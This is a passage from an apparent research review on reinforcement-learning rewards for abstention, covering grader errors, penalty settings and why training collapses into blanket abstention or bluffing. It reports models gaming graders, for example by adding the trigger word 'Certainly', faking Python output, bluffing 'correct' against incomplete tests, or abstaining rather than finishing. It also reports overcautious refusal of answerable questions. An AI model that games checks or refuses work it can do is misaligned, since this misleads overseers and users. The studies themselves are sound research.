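A judge can also match the human pass rate and still be inaccurate. With one of the balanced sets of examples, the judge passed 40 of 87 wrong NExT-QA answers (a false-accept rate of 46%) and failed 42 of 113 right ones (a false-reject rate of 37%), so the errors almost cancelled in the total. At λ = 3, a model graded with those error rates would do best by never answering. With the acceptance-heavy examples, the false-accept rate rises to 76%, and the model would do best by always answering.

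### Why consistent errors do more damage

Some grading errors are random. In *OSReward*, rerunning the same judge on the same recording with some randomness in its output changed 6–9% of verdicts. Other errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish ordinary misjudgements from biases, such as favouring longer or more assertive answers regardless of their content.

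A policy can't learn to trigger a grader's random errors, because the wrong answers that pass by chance have nothing in common, so over many prompts their rewards reinforce no particular habit. But if a grader always passes wrong answers that contain a certain phrase, every such answer reinforces the phrase. The policy then uses it more often, which raises the false-accept rate.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added errors to a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. Random errors mostly slowed training. In another run, the checker passed every answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to start with that word, and its accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under the perfect checker. When the checker instead passed every answer containing "python", the model learned to write something that looked like Python code and invent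 its output, and its accuracy fell below 1%.

Consistent false rejections did less harm in these experiments, because the model could often learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. But if a grader rejects everything on some topic, the model can't avoid the rejections and learns nothing useful about that topic.

The initial error rate didn't reliably predict the outcome. In one comparison, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct number. Accepting only those on one side of the number reduced the initial false-accept rate but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. A developer should therefore also read the wrong answers that the grader passes and look for features they share.

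Random grading errors are sometimes harmful. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's accuracy by only about four points, but reversing 30% made a Llama model's training collapse.

Random errors matter even more when the policy can abstain. If a group contains only right and wrong answers, a random false-accept rate adds the same average amount to every answer's reward, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group average. An abstention earns 0 regardless of the false-accept rate, so leniency makes answering more attractive relative to abstaining. Random false rejections make answering less attractive for the same reason.

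### Recalibrating the grader

Changing the prompt can make a judge stricter without making it better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge given a strict prompt rejected every incorrect program but also 90% of the correct ones. With a more balanced prompt, it passed 97% of correct programs and 92% of incorrect ones. Neither prompt would make this judge useful for training.

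Asking judges for more detail can also increase false rejections. When Farrag asked judges to explain and fix any faults instead of just giving a verdict, the false-reject rate on the corrected labels rose from 3.7% to 5.9%, while false acceptances hardly changed.

Wahi tried to make a code-quality judge less lenient by tightening its definitions and adding score limits for known defects. Over four rounds of changes, exact agreement with the reference scores did not rise above the original 46%. Asking the judge to write its reasons before its score then raised agreement from 43% to 52%. Engineers scored only 15 of the 54 programs, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the rest, so these figures are only rough evidence of agreement with people. The final prompt reached 80% agreement on the 15 programs used for tuning but only 52% on the full set, so a developer needs to run the final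 audit on answers that weren't used for tuning.

The examples in the prompt are easier to fix. Ahmad and colleagues recommend using equal numbers of accepted and rejected examples and averaging results over several sets. Balancing the examples removes one source of leniency, but the 46% false-accept rate came from a balanced set, so the developer still has to measure the grader's errors.

Moving the pass mark reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes a similar trade-off with software tests that rejected too many correct fixes. Loosening the tests cut the false-reject rate from 68% to 34% for one coding model and from 81% to 49% for another, but raised the false-accept rates by 16 and 18 percentage points. The average of the accuracy on correct fixes and the accuracy on incorrect fixes improved for both models.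 But at λ = 3, a false-reject rate of 34% would still make it best never to answer.

If a judge returns a probability, the developer can calculate f and m at several cut-offs and look for one where f is close to λm. Among cut-offs with acceptable thresholds, those with a larger 1 − f − m better separate right answers from wrong ones.

Another option is to leave the grader alone and change λ. For a target threshold T, an answer exactly at the threshold passes with probability p = T(1 − f − m) + f, and the required penalty is λ = p/(1 − p). Keeping a 75% threshold requires λ = 7 if the grader passes half of wrong answers, or λ = 1.5 if it fails a fifth of right answers. This correction assumes that the errors are random and their rates stay the same during training. Misgraded answers still get the wrong reward, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel much of the change in λ.

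A more accurate checker helps with consistent errors, even if it is used only some of the time. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one every tenth step, which undid most of the damage when accuracy had levelled off. To prevent the collapse, they had to use the perfect checker every second step. In most cases the model still produced the trigger phrase, but it learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

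## What models learn when wrong answers cost points

Several research groups have trained copies of the same model with different penalties and kept the rest of the set-up nearly the same. Higher penalties generally led to fewer wrong answers and more abstentions. The share of right answers lost varied much more, from almost none to all.

### A separate model for each penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested the widest range of penalties. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the usual rewards of 1, 0 and −λ and trains a separate model for each value of λ. They used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so a larger penalty does produce larger advantages.

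Their first experiment used logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model reads statements by five to seven inhabitants and has to work out who is a knight and who is a knave. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 puzzles, with about two easy ones for every hard one.

With no penalty for wrong answers (λ = 0), the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 cut wrong answers to a few percent or less. With these penalties, models abstained on roughly 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones.

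At λ = 10, the model was abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 of 312. By step 300 this had fallen to 10%, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95% throughout. The model had therefore not lost its ability to solve the easy puzzles. At λ = 20, it did not recover and ended up abstaining on everything.

The second experiment used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B and the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives averages over 16 attempts at each of 2,538 problems. The last column compares each model with the one in the row above.

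| Penalty λ | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right, among answered | Right answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% | – |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% | 9 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% | 4.8 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 95.8% | 7.6 |

The first point of penalty removed almost half the errors and lowered the share of right answers by less than one percentage point. Part of the drop in errors came from better formatting, because the researchers counted unreadable replies as wrong and these fell from 1.6% to 0.2%.

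Avoiding further errors meant giving up many more right answers, nearly eight for each error avoided as λ rose from 5 to 10. That is still worthwhile if an error really does as much harm as ten right answers do good. The unfavorable ratio between λ = 1 and λ = 2 is unreliable because errors changed by only 0.2 points.

The error counts are also somewhat too high, because between 10% and 21% of the answers marked wrong, depending on the model, differed from the reference only in notation. But the researchers used the same validation problems to choose which version of each model to report, which tends to make results look better than they are.

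Penalties reduce the number of right answers far more when the model is less accurate to begin with. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on four-option questions from medical entrance exams, where it got half right with no penalty. At λ = 5, it answered 7% of the questions and got 87% of those right. Its share of right answers across all questions fell by 44 percentage points, compared with 7 for the mathematics model under the same penalty. At λ = 10, the medical model abstained on 99.6% of questions. This was probably close to its best option, since answering made sense only with at least a 91% chance of being right.

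The pattern also held on a different medical exam with much longer questions, where the λ = 5 model answered 6% of the questions and got 86% of those right.

### Which questions the models skip

A model could reduce its errors by abstaining at random, but it would also skip questions it could have answered correctly. To check for this, Mohamadi and colleagues looked at how the λ = 0 model did on the questions that each penalized model usually skipped.

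On MATH, the λ = 1 model skipped 154 problems. The λ = 0 model got 34% of its attempts at these right, compared with 88% on the full set, so abstention was well targeted. The λ = 10 model skipped 878 problems, and the λ = 0 model got 75% right on those, so the additional skipped problems were largely ones the model could usually solve. Abstention was less well targeted on the medical questions, where the λ = 0 model got 38% right on the questions the λ = 1 model skipped and 50% right overall.

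The losses on some puzzles were large. The paper lists five logic puzzles that the λ = 0 model solved on 86–100% of attempts, while the λ = 10 model abstained on 69–100% of its attempts.

"I don't know" didn't always mean the model couldn't solve the puzzle. Replies were limited to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), and before training about 90% of replies to hard puzzles reached that limit. A reply without a readable answer lost 1.5λ, more than a wrong answer, so it was safer to stop early and abstain. Of 44 abstentions the researchers read, 59% gave time or effort as the reason, e.g. "This is taking too long".

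When the researchers let the λ = 1 model attempt each puzzle up to 64 times, stopping at the first actual answer, its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. The share of its final answers that were wrong also rose, from about 3% to about 7%.

The score for an unfinished reply also matters. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gave 0 points to a reply that used up its token budget without submitting an answer. Under that rule, training with a penalty for wrong answers produced longer replies, more cut-offs and fewer right answers than training with right-or-wrong rewards. If an unfinished reply scores higher than a wrong one, a policy can avoid the penalty by never finishing.

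### Why right-or-wrong rewards remove abstention

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two rewards. The binary reward gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-way reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so the penalty for a wrong answer is λ = 1.

The table shows the difference in a group of eight sampled replies, using advantages before any division by the standard deviation.

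| Replies in the group | Binary: "I don't know" | Binary: wrong | Three-way: "I don't know" | Three-way: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 right, 3 "I don't know", 5 wrong | 0 | 0 | +0.63 | −0.38 |
| 1 right, 3 "I don't know", 4 wrong | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.38 | −0.63 |
| 3 right, 3 "I don't know", 2 wrong | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.13 | −1.13 |

Under the binary reward, an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer. Once a group contains a right answer, training discourages both abstentions and wrong answers. But it also reinforces the right answers, and because those are attempts, the model attempts more questions overall.

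The three-way reward reinforces abstention when a group has more wrong answers than right ones, and discourages it when right answers are in the majority. Wei and colleagues say that any group with a right answer discourages abstention, but the middle row is a counterexample.

They trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with an LLM judge as the grader. They then tested the models on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieval, which gives the model documents from a search. The table shows averages across the four sets. The abstention figures are what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers.

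| | Llama 8B: right | Llama 8B: wrong | Llama 8B: abstained | Qwen 7B: right | Qwen 7B: wrong | Qwen 7B: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without retrieval** | | | | | | |
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| **With retrieval** | | | | | | |
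| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

The binary reward produced the most right answers in every setting and almost eliminated abstention. Without retrieval, it raised wrong answers by about 10 points. Compared with the binary reward, the three-way reward reduced right answers by 6–10 points and wrong answers by 29–58 points.

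These results depended heavily on the grader. When Wei and colleagues replaced the LLM judge with a simple rule-based checker, the Llama model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right. A harsh checker could explain this, because at λ = 1, marking half of all right answers wrong is enough to make abstaining on every question the best strategy.

### Tuning the reward for abstaining

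Another way to vary strictness is to fix the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and change the reward *a* for abstaining. Rescaling as before gives an equivalent penalty of λ = (1 + *a*)/(1 − *a*) and an answering threshold of (1 + *a*)/2.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, did this with two small models on the same kind of medical exam questions.

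| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent λ | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Granite went from answering everything to answering nothing, while Qwen changed gradually. The test set had about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the contrast between the models is much larger.

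Their starting accuracy may explain this. Before training, Granite got 47% of the questions right. If it couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, abstaining on everything would be best at any threshold above 47%. Qwen started at 67.5%, above the highest threshold in the table.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) uses this reasoning to predict a tipping point at λ = p/(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy before training. The paper's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 70% of a set of school mathematics problems, which puts the predicted tipping point at λ = 2.3. The model kept answering at λ = 2.9 but had almost stopped at λ = 9.4.

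The formula gives 0.9 for Granite and 2.1 for Jha and colleagues' Qwen model, which fits the table. The formula is only a rough guide, because a model that can identify its better answers can still gain points by giving those. The medical model in *Honesty over Accuracy* had a tipping point of 1 but still answered 21% of questions at λ = 2.

Changing the reward did not make the model abstain more when it almost never abstained to begin with. On MATH, Granite said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its replies before training. After reinforcement learning with a = −0.25, that rate was zero, and the model got 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues then tried fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning, on examples where "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning with a = −0.5, this version abstained on 39% of the problems and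 got 26% wrong, but it got only 35% right.

Jha and colleagues find that this model made half as many errors as the untrained model, but its accuracy was about 10 points lower. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, though, its rate of right answers was 31 points lower and its error rate only 8 points lower. Random examples probably taught the model to say "I don't know" but not when to say it.

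Wei and colleagues also trained TruthRL models with retrieval, using abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. As the reward increased, abstention on CRAG rose from 15% to 24% to 34%, and wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% to 16%. They conclude that a reward of 0 is best, but their main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. It therefore penalizes each wrong answer by 1 point, the same penalty that a reward of 0 implies. If the penalty were 3 points, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score highest.

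The right setting can also depend on whether a question has an answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards abstention on unanswerable questions and tests different penalties for abstaining on answerable ones. With no such penalty, the model declined many more answerable questions and its accuracy on them dropped sharply. A penalty of 1 worked better than 0.5. This method needs training data that labels which questions are answerable.

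### Adapting the reward to what the model knows

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the three-way reward could make models far too cautious. They trained a Llama and a Qwen model on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. Early in training, most of the groups that affected abstention contained only wrong answers and "I don't know", so they reinforced abstention. In the run with the smallest batches, the Llama model soon abstained on every question.

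KARL uses each group of sampled answers to estimate whether the model knows a question's answer. If at least one sample is right, right answers earn 1, and errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1.

Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use a plain right-or-wrong reward, so that the model learns to recall as much as it can before it becomes cautious. In the second, every question uses the KARL reward. The table shows the results on Natural Questions.

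| | Llama 8B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen 7B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39% / 55% / 6% | 23% / 45% / 33% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56% / 44% / 0% | 37% / 63% / 0% |
| Three-way reward | 35% / 12% / 54% | 12% / 5% / 83% |
| KARL | 43% / 17% / 41% | 26% / 24% / 50% |

KARL kept more right answers than the three-way reward but also produced more errors. Gao and colleagues rank it first using a reliability score that penalizes both guessing and excessive caution. With a penalty of 1 per error, KARL does slightly better than the three-way reward for Llama (26 points against 23) but worse for Qwen (2 against 7). Some of KARL's apparent advantage therefore comes from being more lenient.

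A rough calculation shows how lenient this scheme is. Suppose seven of the eight replies in a group attempt the question, and any attempt is right with probability q. If the eighth reply abstains, it earns 1 if the other seven are all wrong and −1 otherwise. If it answers, it earns 1 with probability q and −1 otherwise. Abstaining is therefore better only when (1 − q)⁷ > q, or when q is below about 20%. A fixed penalty of about 0.25 for wrong answers would give the same threshold, if right answers earned 1 and abstaining earned 0. The threshold rises as more of the group abstains, and it also depends on the group size, so a developer can't set it directly from how harmful an error is.

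The mix of rewards in the first stage mattered. When Gao and colleagues used only the right-or-wrong reward there, the model stopped producing "I don't know" and never started again in the second stage, because no sampled replies contained it. When they used only the KARL reward, final accuracy was 36% instead of 43%.

*TIAR* (2026) also adapts the reward but keeps the threshold at 50%. Its reward for abstaining falls as more attempts in the group succeed, from 1 when none do to 0 when half do and −1 when all do. Abstaining is still the better choice only when an attempt is more likely to be wrong than right, but the incentive to abstain or answer is stronger on questions far from the threshold.

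Too much caution learned on one task can spread to others. After Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on Natural Questions with the three-way reward, it abstained on 28% of a set of reasoning problems, up from 2%, and its accuracy fell from 64% to 53%. The version trained with KARL abstained on 11% and was 62.5% accurate.

### Telling one model the penalty

Training a separate model for every penalty takes a lot of compute, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on MATH with a penalty (λ) of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 stated in each prompt. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models.

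The model seems to have mostly learned a single compromise across the different penalties. A policy that ignores the stated penalty earns the same average reward as it would under a fixed penalty equal to the mean, (0 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 10)/5 = 3.6. A model trained with the penalty fixed at 3.6 did slightly better than the one given the penalty in the prompt.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported the earlier failure with stated targets, which He and colleagues blamed on GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division can't explain the weak response in Mohamadi and colleagues' experiment, because they used Dr. GRPO, which omits it. Less training might explain it. Their model saw about 38,000 prompts, drawn from fewer than 4,000 problems, while He and colleagues' successful model saw about 150,000 prompts from 30,000 problems.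 Gradually changing the reward scale may also have helped He and colleagues' model. Neither study isolates the effect of training length, so the cause remains uncertain.

### What recurs across the studies

| Study | Model sizes (parameters) | Training tasks | Penalties λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamadi and colleagues | 1.7 and 4 billion | Logic puzzles, mathematics, medical exams | 0–20 |
| Wei and colleagues (TruthRL) | 3–70 billion | Factual questions | 0.33–3 |
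| Jha and colleagues | 2 and 4 billion | Medical exams, mathematics | 0.03–1.86 |
| Gao and colleagues | 7 and 8 billion | Factual questions | 1, and adaptive |
| He and colleagues | 4 and 30 billion | Mathematics, factual questions | 0–9, stated in the prompt |

The most consistent result is that training with right-or-wrong rewards almost eliminates abstention. This holds for puzzles, mathematics and factual questions, and in both the Llama and Qwen families. Penalizing wrong answers reliably reduces errors if the model already abstains sometimes.

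Blanket abstention also appeared at very different penalties: λ = 20 on the puzzles, 10 on Mohamadi and colleagues' medical questions and 1.86 for Granite. With the three-way reward at λ = 1, Wei and colleagues' models kept answering many questions, while one of Gao and colleagues' runs collapsed into complete abstention. A penalty that worked in one study is therefore a poor guide for another model, dataset or batch size.

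A model can answer fewer questions without having lost ability. When He and colleagues told their 30-billion-parameter model to answer every question, it got 64.1% right, compared with 64.0% for a model trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards.

The benefit may shrink as models improve, because better models make fewer errors to begin with. On CRAG with retrieval, the three-way reward cut wrong answers from 45% to 22% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 26% to 17% for a 70-billion-parameter one. The 70-billion-parameter model was the largest in any of these studies, and Wei and colleagues report results for it only at λ = 1. Researchers used fixed penalties above 3 only on models with 4 billion parameters or fewer.

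These studies did not test the effect on frontier models. Leading developers use reinforcement learning but, as Mohamadi and colleagues note, don't document their reward functions. The training tasks in these studies also had short answers that a grader could mark as right, wrong or "I don't know". A frontier model that spends hours on a software project can get part of it right, ask for help or report doubts, and none of these experiments tested how to score any of these.

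## Why training can end in blanket abstention or in bluffing

The answering threshold λ/(1 + λ) is optimal for someone who knows the scoring rule and acts on it. A training algorithm only makes the replies a model already samples a little more or less likely. The size of each adjustment depends on how often the model answers, the other replies in the group and what the model is learning from other questions. A model can therefore stop answering questions it gets right 95% of the time. With other payoffs, it can learn to make unsupported claims because the grader doesn't check them.

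### Why an over-cautious model gets stuck

Many training set-ups include an anchor, a term that penalises the model for drifting from its starting version and that developers expect to prevent extreme changes in behaviour. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the anchor does little to prevent blanket abstention, because it weakens along with the reward signal as answers become rare.

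Suppose the model answers a question with probability a, and its answer is right with probability q. An answer earns m = q − λ(1 − q) points on average, so the average reward is a × m. Training changes a through its log-odds, v = ln(a/(1 − a)). A small change in v changes a by a(1 − a) times as much, so the reward pushes on v with a force of

a(1 − a) × m.

The usual anchor is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities are from the starting model's. If the log-odds started at v₀ and the anchor has strength β, it pulls v back with a force of

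a(1 − a) × β(v₀ − v).

Both forces contain the factor a(1 − a), which is close to zero when the model almost always abstains.

Suppose the penalty is 3 and the model gets a question right half the time, so each answer loses 1 point on average. The model starts out answering 88% of the time, and β is 0.01.

| Probability of answering | a(1 − a) | Push towards abstaining | Pull back towards the start |
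|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.00065 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.000011 |

Even in the last row, the pull is only about a tenth as strong as the push. The two would balance at an answering probability of about 10⁻⁴³.

Abstaining is right for this question, but the same factor applies to a question the model has wrongly stopped answering. If the model has a 0.01% chance of answering, it almost never samples an answer, so the reward for being right has almost no effect.

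An entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, fades in the same way. Swapping the two models in the KL formula would keep the pull from fading, but developers don't normally use that version.

### Three conditions for collapse

Che and colleagues' mathematical model produces a collapse when three conditions hold together:

- Answering every question loses points on average, i.e. the average accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ).
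- All questions share the mechanism that decides whether to answer, and that mechanism can respond only to a limited degree to how sure the model is. A push on one question then changes the probability of answering others.
- Abstaining is one of the replies the model can choose during training.

Removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse. For example, if each question had its own setting, training would bring nearly every question to the correct side of the threshold. With a shared setting, losses on hard questions also lower the probability of answering easy ones. A developer can remove the third condition by training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and applying the threshold only after training.

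The trained model can recover from the collapse by slowly learning to favour the questions worth answering, but in the mathematical model this may take far longer than a normal training run.

### Easy questions go unanswered within ten steps

Che and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with short factual questions and a threshold of 82%, which corresponds to a penalty of 4.5 points per wrong answer. In the training mix, 80% of the questions were hard (the model got them right 15–35% of the time) and 20% were easy (it got them right at least 90% of the time). Assuming typical accuracies of 25% and 95%, the model loses about 3.1 points on average when it answers a hard question and gains about 0.7 when it answers an easy one. Answering everything therefore loses about 2.4 points per question.

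Each reply had to start with one of two marker words, for answering or refusing, so the researchers could directly read the probability of answering. They trained the model with RLOO, which compares each reply's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps in all three runs. By step 8,000, it was at most 0.00002. The model still got 94–97% of these questions right when the researchers forced it to answer, so it hadn't forgotten the answers.

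In matched control runs, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept everything else the same, including the anchor. The median stayed at 1.000 throughout, which is strong evidence that losses on the hard questions caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. At the end of training, the reward gradient on a fixed batch was zero in the collapsed runs, compared with 108 in a control run.

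A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly, although this model abstained more at the start, answering only about half of the questions it could get right. Its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943, and the median ended at 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65 because the model still declined many easy questions. A recovery this late is of little practical use, since most of the penalty experiments described so far lasted a few hundred steps.

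The researchers chose the question mix so that answering everything would lose points, and used models from only one family. Their two-marker format also makes abstaining unusually easy to learn. They didn't test models that can decline in their own words at any point in a reply.

### Similar collapses in a maze

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of collapse in a very different task. A small neural network navigating a maze could earn 1 point by reaching a goal, or a smaller reward c by retreating to a nearby safe square. Hitting a wall or running out of time earned nothing.

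With c = 0.4, both GRPO and RLOO produced a network that always retreated after only a few updates. In further tests with RLOO, the useful range of c was narrow. At 0.1 the network stopped using the safe square, at 0.2 it kept some ability to reach the goal but soon stopped improving, and at 0.3 or more it always retreated. A reward of 0.3 is equivalent to a penalty of only 0.43 under the conversion λ = c/(1 − c). Entropy bonuses didn't help, as Che and colleagues' analysis would predict. In a separate experiment with mathematics problems, a language model trained with RLOO also learned to always abstain.

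Arora and colleagues propose changing what the training algorithm maximizes. Instead of the average reward, they use

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error).

The logarithm gives successes more weight as they become rarer, so the training signal doesn't fade as the model approaches blanket abstention.

The new objective also changes the best policy, and it prevents blanket abstention partly by preserving some bad guesses. If an answer is right with probability q, the best policy is to always answer when q ≥ c and otherwise to answer with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q). At c = 0.8, the model should answer a question with a 20% chance of success a quarter of the time, whereas under the ordinary threshold it should always abstain.

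This may explain part of the result on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest. Compared with the setting that always encourages an answer, the most cautious setting (c = 0.8) cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 points. Even so, at most two-thirds of the answers it still gave could have been right, which is below the 80% threshold.

### Why every penalty can act like 1

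RLOO preserves the relative size of the penalty, but standard GRPO can erase it by dividing by the standard deviation, as in the earlier example with two wrong answers and two abstentions. This matters most when the model answers so rarely that a typical group contains at most one answer.

Take a group of eight replies with one answer and seven abstentions. If the answer is wrong, the rewards are −λ and seven zeros. The mean is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8, so the answer's advantage is

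(−λ + λ/8) / (λ√7/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65.

The penalty cancels. A lone right answer gets +2.65 by the same calculation.

| Penalty λ | Right answer, no division | Wrong answer, no division | Right answer, with division | Wrong answer, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.88 | −0.88 | +2.65 | −2.65 |
| 4.5 | +0.88 | −3.94 | +2.65 | −2.65 |
| 9 | +0.88 | −7.88 | +2.65 | −2.65 |

With division, every row is the same as for a penalty of 1, apart from a common scale factor. Training then encourages the model to answer whenever its answer is more than 50% likely to be right, whatever threshold the developer intended.

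If a model gets a question right 60% of the time and the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5, the average advantage of a lone answer is 0.6 × 0.88 − 0.4 × 3.94 = −1.05 without division by the standard deviation, so training discourages it. Dividing changes the average to 0.6 × 2.65 − 0.4 × 2.65 = +0.53, so training encourages it.

When answers are common, groups usually contain several, and the intended threshold of 82% still applies. For questions the model would get right 50% to 82% of the time, training therefore discourages answers while they are common and encourages them once they are rare. If questions don't affect one another, the answer rate for these questions settles on the order of one in G, where G is the group size, so it depends much more on group size than on the penalty.

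Che and colleagues checked this by training a tiny component to choose between answering and abstaining, on top of a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter model. Once answers were rare, the push from training was the same at every penalty they compared. Raising the group size from 64 to 256 lowered the answer rate at which this began by a factor of 3.8, close to the predicted 4.

Division doesn't prevent a collapse either, since it still pushes the model to abstain on questions it gets right less than half the time. As answers become rare, most groups also stop contributing to training, because they contain only abstentions and their advantages are all zero. If the model answers 0.1% of the time, this happens in 99.2% of groups of eight. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples new ones. This makes each training step more effective but takes more samples, and Che and colleagues calculate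 that the reward would drive the collapse just as far for the same number of sampled replies.

### When bluffing pays more than trying

In abstention training, "I don't know" gets a guaranteed reward, while an answer is rewarded only if it's right. Other replies can create the same conflict. Suppose a model has to judge whether a program is correct. It can prove that the program has a bug by giving an input that makes the program fail, but passing a set of tests can't prove that the program has no bugs. A grader with incomplete tests therefore rewards "correct" for every buggy program its tests miss, so a model that bluffs by saying "correct" on those programs is sure to be rewarded.

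Bottman and Oblomkov describe this with three numbers:

- b is the reward for the reply that the grader doesn't check.
- r is the reward for an attempt that passes the check. A failed attempt earns 0.
- p is the probability that an attempt passes, measured before reinforcement learning.

If a fraction p of attempts pass and each pass earns a reward r, an attempt earns pr on average. A bluff earns b, so the model should keep making attempts through training when pr > b. If b is 0.3 and 73.5% of the model's attempts pass, r has to be above 0.3/0.735 ≈ 0.41.

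The earlier threshold is a special case of this rule. Adding λ to every reward in abstention training gives 1 + λ for a right answer, λ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Then r = 1 + λ and b = λ, so the condition pr/b > 1 becomes p > λ/(1 + λ). Here the guaranteed reward is for "I don't know", and a collapse means that the model abstains even on questions it could answer correctly.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven conditions, with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. No run above pr/b = 1 ended in collapse. Below 1, most runs collapsed, but some recovered. None of these runs divided advantages by the standard deviation. For one of their models, they calculated that doing so would lower the threshold from 1 to 0.77, but they didn't train a model to check.

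### The race between bluffs and better attempts

Their main task was a logic exercise in which the model reads some facts and rules and decides whether a goal follows from them. Claiming that the goal follows earns a reward of 0.6, even without a valid proof. Claiming that it doesn't follow earns a reward of r if the model also gives a valid list of everything that does follow. The researchers measured honesty as how often the model said a goal didn't follow when it in fact didn't.

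Below the threshold, bluffs earn more on average than honest attempts, so honest attempts become rarer. But the checker rewards only valid attempts, so the remaining ones improve. If they improve fast enough, pr/b rises above 1 before they disappear, and honest attempts become more common again.

The researchers tested this explanation with random-reward controls, in which each attempt earned r with probability p, whether or not it was valid. The average reward at the start was the same, but the model gained nothing by improving. The table shows honesty at the end of training on the easier version of the task.

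| Starting pr/b | Checked attempts | Random pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% in both runs | 0% |
| 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 68–85% in four runs | 0–1% in four runs |
| 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |

At 0.95, the four checked runs first fell to between 6% and 48%. Their success rate then rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which brought the ratio to about 1.07. By the end, attempts were valid 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's, and only about 1 point of that gain came from attempting easier questions.

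Chance plays a large part in the outcome near the threshold. On a harder version of the task, the researchers predicted before training that each run at 0.92 would have a 4–13% chance of recovering within 160 steps. None of the three runs recovered, but they ended at 20–47%, while all three runs with random rewards ended near zero.

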